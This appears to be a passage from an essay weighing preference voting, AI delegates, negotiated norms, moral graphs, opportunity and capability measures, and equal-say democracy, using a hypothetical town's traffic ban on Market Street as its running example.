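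Defenders could also point out that people who send agents still change their minds. In the experiment with 746 people, participants' own budgets moved an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 after they spoke for themselves. But some of this movement is probably noise, because people rarely give the same four percentages twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with nothing in between. The critics' evidence has limits too. In Dallas, meeting opponents in person changed many people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared ten months later.

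The critics' argument about the losing side is stronger. If the ban passes by 5,200 votes to 4,800, its opponents can ask for a recount, and anyone can follow how the votes become a result. If agents cast the votes, opponents can also ask whether 201 of the agents got their owners' views wrong, which a recount can't settle.

Agents are therefore easier to defend for small decisions in which Ruth would otherwise have no say than for the traffic ban, where she can vote herself. For the ban, her agent could suggest a vote and wait for her to confirm it. The council would then have to decide how to count residents who don't reply. If most residents ignored the message, as most Habermolt users left their agents' opinions unchanged, counting silence as consent would leave the decision mainly to the agents' guesses, while counting it as abstention would leave it to the residents who replied. The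 council could accept silence as consent for placing a bench but require a reply for closing the road.

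## Should automated government rest on something other than preferences?

Whether the town counts Ruth's votes, her agent's votes or her silence, it is still trying to find out which option she prefers. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers think the software should work from something else, such as norms that residents have agreed on, the values behind their choices, or what people are able to do. Or the town could stop trying to discover what residents want and give them a fair way to decide. Each of these would change how the town settles the traffic ban, but most still depend on what residents say.

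### Norms that different people can accept

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each thing she cares about, weighs those things against each other, and then decides. A record of her decision leaves out the earlier steps.

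Suppose Ruth gives the ban 8 out of 10 for quiet and 3 for convenience, and gives the open road 2 for quiet and 9 for convenience. If quiet gets 55 percent of the weight, the ban wins by 5.75 to 5.15. If it gets 45 percent, the open road wins by 5.85 to 5.25. Ruth can therefore reverse her answer without changing what she believes about the street or which two things she cares about.

Sometimes a person has no ranking of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, yet not find the two equally good. If Ruth feels like this about the ban, she has to answer a yes-or-no question without having a preference, so her answer may well change. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl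 in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, which the people they affect should negotiate. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. The proposal is about AI systems in general, but a town could use it too. Drivers, shopkeepers, disabled residents and people who live on Market Street might agree on three standards:

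- Nobody loses their only way of getting to the chemist.
- People on Market Street can sleep at night.
- No regular journey takes more than ten minutes longer.

The software would then test each plan against the standards. A total ban would fail because some people can't reach the chemist without a car, and leaving the road open would fail because lorries wake people up. A night-time ban with permits for disabled drivers might meet all three. The residents would not have to agree on how much quiet is worth, or even on why it matters.

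A rainy morning wouldn't change this decision, but only because the town leaves the agreement in force. The result of a vote would be just as steady if the town left it in force. The negotiators also have to judge whether ten minutes is too long, and their answers may vary as much as their answers about the ban.

If the negotiators can't agree, the paper suggests using norms they would have agreed on under hypothetical conditions. This has the same problem as idealised preferences, because a resident who rejects the deal can't check whether she would have accepted it under those conditions. The paper also suggests that people who disagree could each use their own AI system where this does little harm to others, but the residents all share Market Street and need a single rule for it. If the road stays open until everyone agrees, drivers who want it open can refuse to negotiate.

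The result also depends on who takes part. Li warns that the quality of this kind of alignment may depend on whether a community has the institutions to support it. Hauliers can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a night nurse on Market Street may be asleep when the meetings are held.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect people's values directly. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well, rather than just a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

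The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. Another is about a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the third is about the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what an AI should consider when it replies. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot might ask what good the rule protected, or ask for a story about a time they had lived by that value. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Ninety-seven percent of participants completed a card.

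Each participant also read three stories, written by GPT-4, about someone moving from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers picked the winning values using PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit if the values pointing to it also rank highly.

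About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, including people whose value hadn't come out on top. The arrows formed only one small circle, in which following the "wiser" value at each step led back to the start. The researchers left that circle out when they combined the results.

In the town, the software would interview residents about what they notice on Market Street. One might care whether her children can cross alone, and another whether his father can still get to the shops. The winning card might combine both concerns. But both a ban with permits and an open road with a low speed limit and more crossings would fit that card, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

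The arrows may also be unreliable, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If most people in each half thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the values.

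Each arrow was also based on few judgments. Five hundred people judging three stories each would give 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If 60 percent of the public thinks one value is wiser than another, a random group of 15 would still fail to produce a majority for that view 21 percent of the time. If people also give their usual answer only 87 percent of the time, the failure rate rises to about 28 percent. A larger study would reduce this error, but not any bias in the stories.

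### Are values steadier than policy choices?

The moral graph can solve the instability problem only if people's values are steadier than their policy choices. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking the same people about both on two occasions. Klingefjord and colleagues measured how people felt after a process that typically took 15 minutes, which doesn't show whether they would produce the same values card a month later.

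The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the project, reports that people agree much more when the question is slightly more abstract. But people who agree today could all change their minds tomorrow. An abstract question may also get agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. Almost everyone, for example, wants safe streets. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier attempt to collect public values, which produced principles such as "The AI should be fun".

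The indirect evidence is mixed. Steady averages, like those in the Dutch immigration panel, could reflect steady values, but averaging also smooths out noise. In the kidney studies, some participants seemed to change how much weight they gave to different facts about a patient.

Bartels's view of citizens' attitudes would suggest that even perfectly steady values might not settle the question of the ban. In the example above, Ruth cared about quiet and convenience throughout, but a small change in how much weight she gave each reversed her answer.

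To find out, the town could ask 500 residents to choose between two traffic plans and between two values cards, then ask them again a month later. The two choices would need to be about equally hard, because people answer more consistently when one option is clearly better. If only 10 percent switched cards while 25 percent switched plans, the case for using values would be much stronger.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further with "thick models of value", which would record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms. Software could then tell an enduring value from a fad, an addiction or the effect of social pressure. The models are partly intended to let AI representatives respond to new situations without polling people each time. For example, a powerful company's AI might get permits for a project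 that would displace thousands of people before they have time to object. AI representatives with models of the residents' values could start negotiating immediately.

The researchers describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They criticise attempts to idealise preferences because somebody has to decide what counts as full information, but their own approach also requires somebody to decide what counts as a value. If a resident loves driving her old car through the centre on Sundays, that may be a taste or part of how she wants to live. The researchers say they want to limit only the form that values take and leave their content to each person, but here a decision about form could determine whether her Sunday drive counts at all.

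### Opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden accepts that people's preferences are often unstable, but doesn't want anyone to correct them. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he reports that about 25 percent of people choose differently when they face the same choice twice within a few minutes. That is close to the 23 percent in Jenke and King's political surveys.

Sugden also describes an experiment in which researchers asked people whether they would listen to an annoying noise for an amount taken from the first three digits of their social security number, then had them name their own price. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than those below it. He sees nothing irrational in either a high or a low price, and there may be no correct price for the researchers to discover.

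Sugden's example is buying a cold, sweet drink on a hot day. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, and might not have bought this one if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. He consistently values being able to buy the drink, even though his wish for it changes. Sugden (2004) had already applied this idea to economic systems in *The opportunity criterion*, arguing that they should be judged by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's preferences are consistent.

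This works well when residents can each choose for themselves. If the town lets people pick a delivery time every week, Ruth can choose Monday this week and Thursday the next, and her neighbours don't have to do anything. Software that offered her this choice wouldn't need to decide which of her preferences was right.

Sugden's criterion works less well for the traffic ban. With the road open, Ruth can drive through the centre or walk along a noisy street. With the ban, she can drive around the centre or walk along a quiet street. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, points out that the criterion can rank one set of options above another only if it contains everything in the other set and something more. Neither of Ruth's sets contains the other. To compare them, the town would need to know how different the options are and how much they matter to people, which is hard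 to find out without asking about preferences.

Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* extends the criterion to allow comparisons of more arrangements. It is still harder to apply to a street than to a shop, because a shop can sell lemonade to Ruth and water to her neighbour, but a street can't be quiet for Ruth while it is full of her neighbour's lorries. The software could look for changes that add options without removing any, such as a new footpath, but somebody would have to pay for it.

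van Emmerick and Dold, in *Opportunity, not Welfare*, apply Sugden's idea to law, because people's preferences can depend on which law is in force. Ruth is a good example, since she came to like the ban after living with it. If each rule creates its own supporters, a poll can't provide a neutral comparison. However, counting opportunities doesn't choose between the two rules either.

Another objection is that some people want fewer opportunities. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for junk food. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that such wishes are less common than his critic Christian Schubert suggests. That may be true of junk food, but people also limit their later political choices whenever they adopt a constitution.

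### What people are able to do

Sen proposed judging societies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. A resident may have the legal right to visit the chemist but no way of getting there. Under Sen's approach, this counts as a lack even if she has got used to it and tells a pollster she doesn't mind.

To decide on the ban this way, the town would collect facts about people's lives. Suppose 300 residents can't walk far and 900 children live near the school:

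| | Residents with limited mobility who can reach the chemist | Children who can safely walk to school |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 300 | 350 |
| Total ban | 120 | 800 |
| Ban with permits | 300 | 750 |

The ban with permits is at least as good as the open road on both measures, so the town can choose between those two without deciding how many safe walks are worth one trip to the chemist. The figures also wouldn't change if Ruth had a bad evening.

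The choice gets harder if the town adds another measure. Suppose the ban with permits also means that 200 fewer people can get to work within half an hour. The town then has to decide whether having 400 more children walk safely to school is worth that loss. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, whereas Sen thought the public should discuss which ones matter and how much. A town that followed Sen would ask residents to set the weights, and their answers could change from one day to the next, though the town might need to ask only once every few years.

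A related idea is to settle as little as possible in advance. If we don't know what people will want in thirty years, forbidding an option may be a serious mistake, so an institution's designers should forbid only what they are confident is bad. This might explain why many constitutional rules are prohibitions. The idea is a conjecture, and nobody has shown how uncertain a designer must be before leaving an option open.

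For the town, it would favour bollards that workers can remove over a row of houses built across the road. But it wouldn't help decide whether the bollards should be up or down, because either choice is easy to reverse. It also conflicts with people's need to plan, since a baker deciding whether to sell her van wants the council to settle the matter.

### Equal say

The remaining proposal is to rely on people's power to remove their rulers, which doesn't require the town to discover what people really want. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that voting can't reveal the will of the people, because different rules for combining votes can give different results, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He thought elections were valuable because they let people remove their rulers. Even if removal were sometimes random, the threat of it would limit what rulers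 dared to do.

Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that circular majorities are rare in practice. He re-examined Riker's historical examples, including disputes over slavery before the American Civil War, and argued that Riker had misread them. If Mackie is right, votes usually show what a majority wanted at the time, though this doesn't settle whether it would want the same thing a month later.

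Riker's minimal view allows for a lot of instability in preferences, but not an unlimited amount. If every voter tossed a coin, a good mayor would be as likely to lose office as a bad one, and neither would have a reason to behave well. The evidence on response instability doesn't suggest that voters choose this randomly.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a more positive reason for voting. People disagree about what is fair, and they tend to judge it from the point of view of their own interests. If one group imposes its view, it treats everyone else's judgment as worth less. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way everyone can see. Waldron and Viehoff also connect the authority of democratic law to equality.

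On this view, the town would vote on the ban at a fixed time, and everyone would know when they could next try to change the result. Ruth's November vote would count even though she was annoyed about the traffic. The result would bind her because she had an equal say in the process, so the council wouldn't have to show that her vote matched her settled preference.

If software could predict every resident's vote perfectly, a town that aimed only to follow preferences could cancel the vote and lose nothing. But if authority comes from an equal say, cancelling the vote would remove what made the decision binding on residents, even though the result would be the same. More accurate AI delegates wouldn't solve this problem, though residents could still choose to authorise them.

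Software could still carry out decisions. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider suggests giving an online community an AI agent that follows a constitution written in ordinary language. The constitution could set the number of votes needed to change it, and a supermajority could overrule the agent. People could then control the system without knowing how to program it.

But an AI agent can give different answers to the same question, as Schneider acknowledges. It might decide on Monday that an electric delivery tricycle counts as a motor vehicle and on Thursday that it doesn't, even though the residents' rule hasn't changed. Edelman and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI systems that rely on broad written principles. The town could reduce the problem by making the agent publish its rulings and follow them in later cases unless residents or a court overturn them.

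Equal say doesn't make every result acceptable or lasting, so the town would still need entrenched rights as well as delays or repeated votes.

### The case for keeping preferences

Fumagalli defends preferences while accepting that they have serious problems. The defence allows that preferences may be only evidence of what is good for you, so getting what you prefer need not be the same as being well off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also keeps preferences as evidence, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. On either view, there is reason to ask Ruth what she thinks of the ban.

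They differ on what to do when her answers conflict with another standard. Suppose 60 percent of residents vote against the ban four times in two years, but the top-ranked value in the moral graph is one that the ban would serve best. The graph may reflect something the residents missed. It may also misrepresent their values, or rest on a story that GPT-4 made too persuasive. If the software keeps the ban, it overrules a large and steady majority based on its own interpretation of their values.

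The abortion interviews are a milder example of this conflict. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the graph can be used to identify relevant experience without anyone selecting experts. A defender of preferences might ask why the value should rank higher than its direct votes would place it.

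The charge of paternalism, meaning that officials overrule people for their own good, is most serious for capabilities and thick values, because somebody has to decide which abilities or concerns count. It also applies to norms that residents never agreed to. It is weaker against Sugden's view, since he rejects preference satisfaction partly because economists have used it to correct people's choices. It is also weaker against an equal vote, which leaves the decision with the residents.

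Values and capabilities are therefore most useful before the vote. The interviews might reveal that many opponents of the ban worry about getting to the chemist, and the figures might show that permits would solve this. The council could then put a better plan on the ballot. If residents still rejected it, the software could publish an argument that they were mistaken, but the road would stay open until they voted otherwise.
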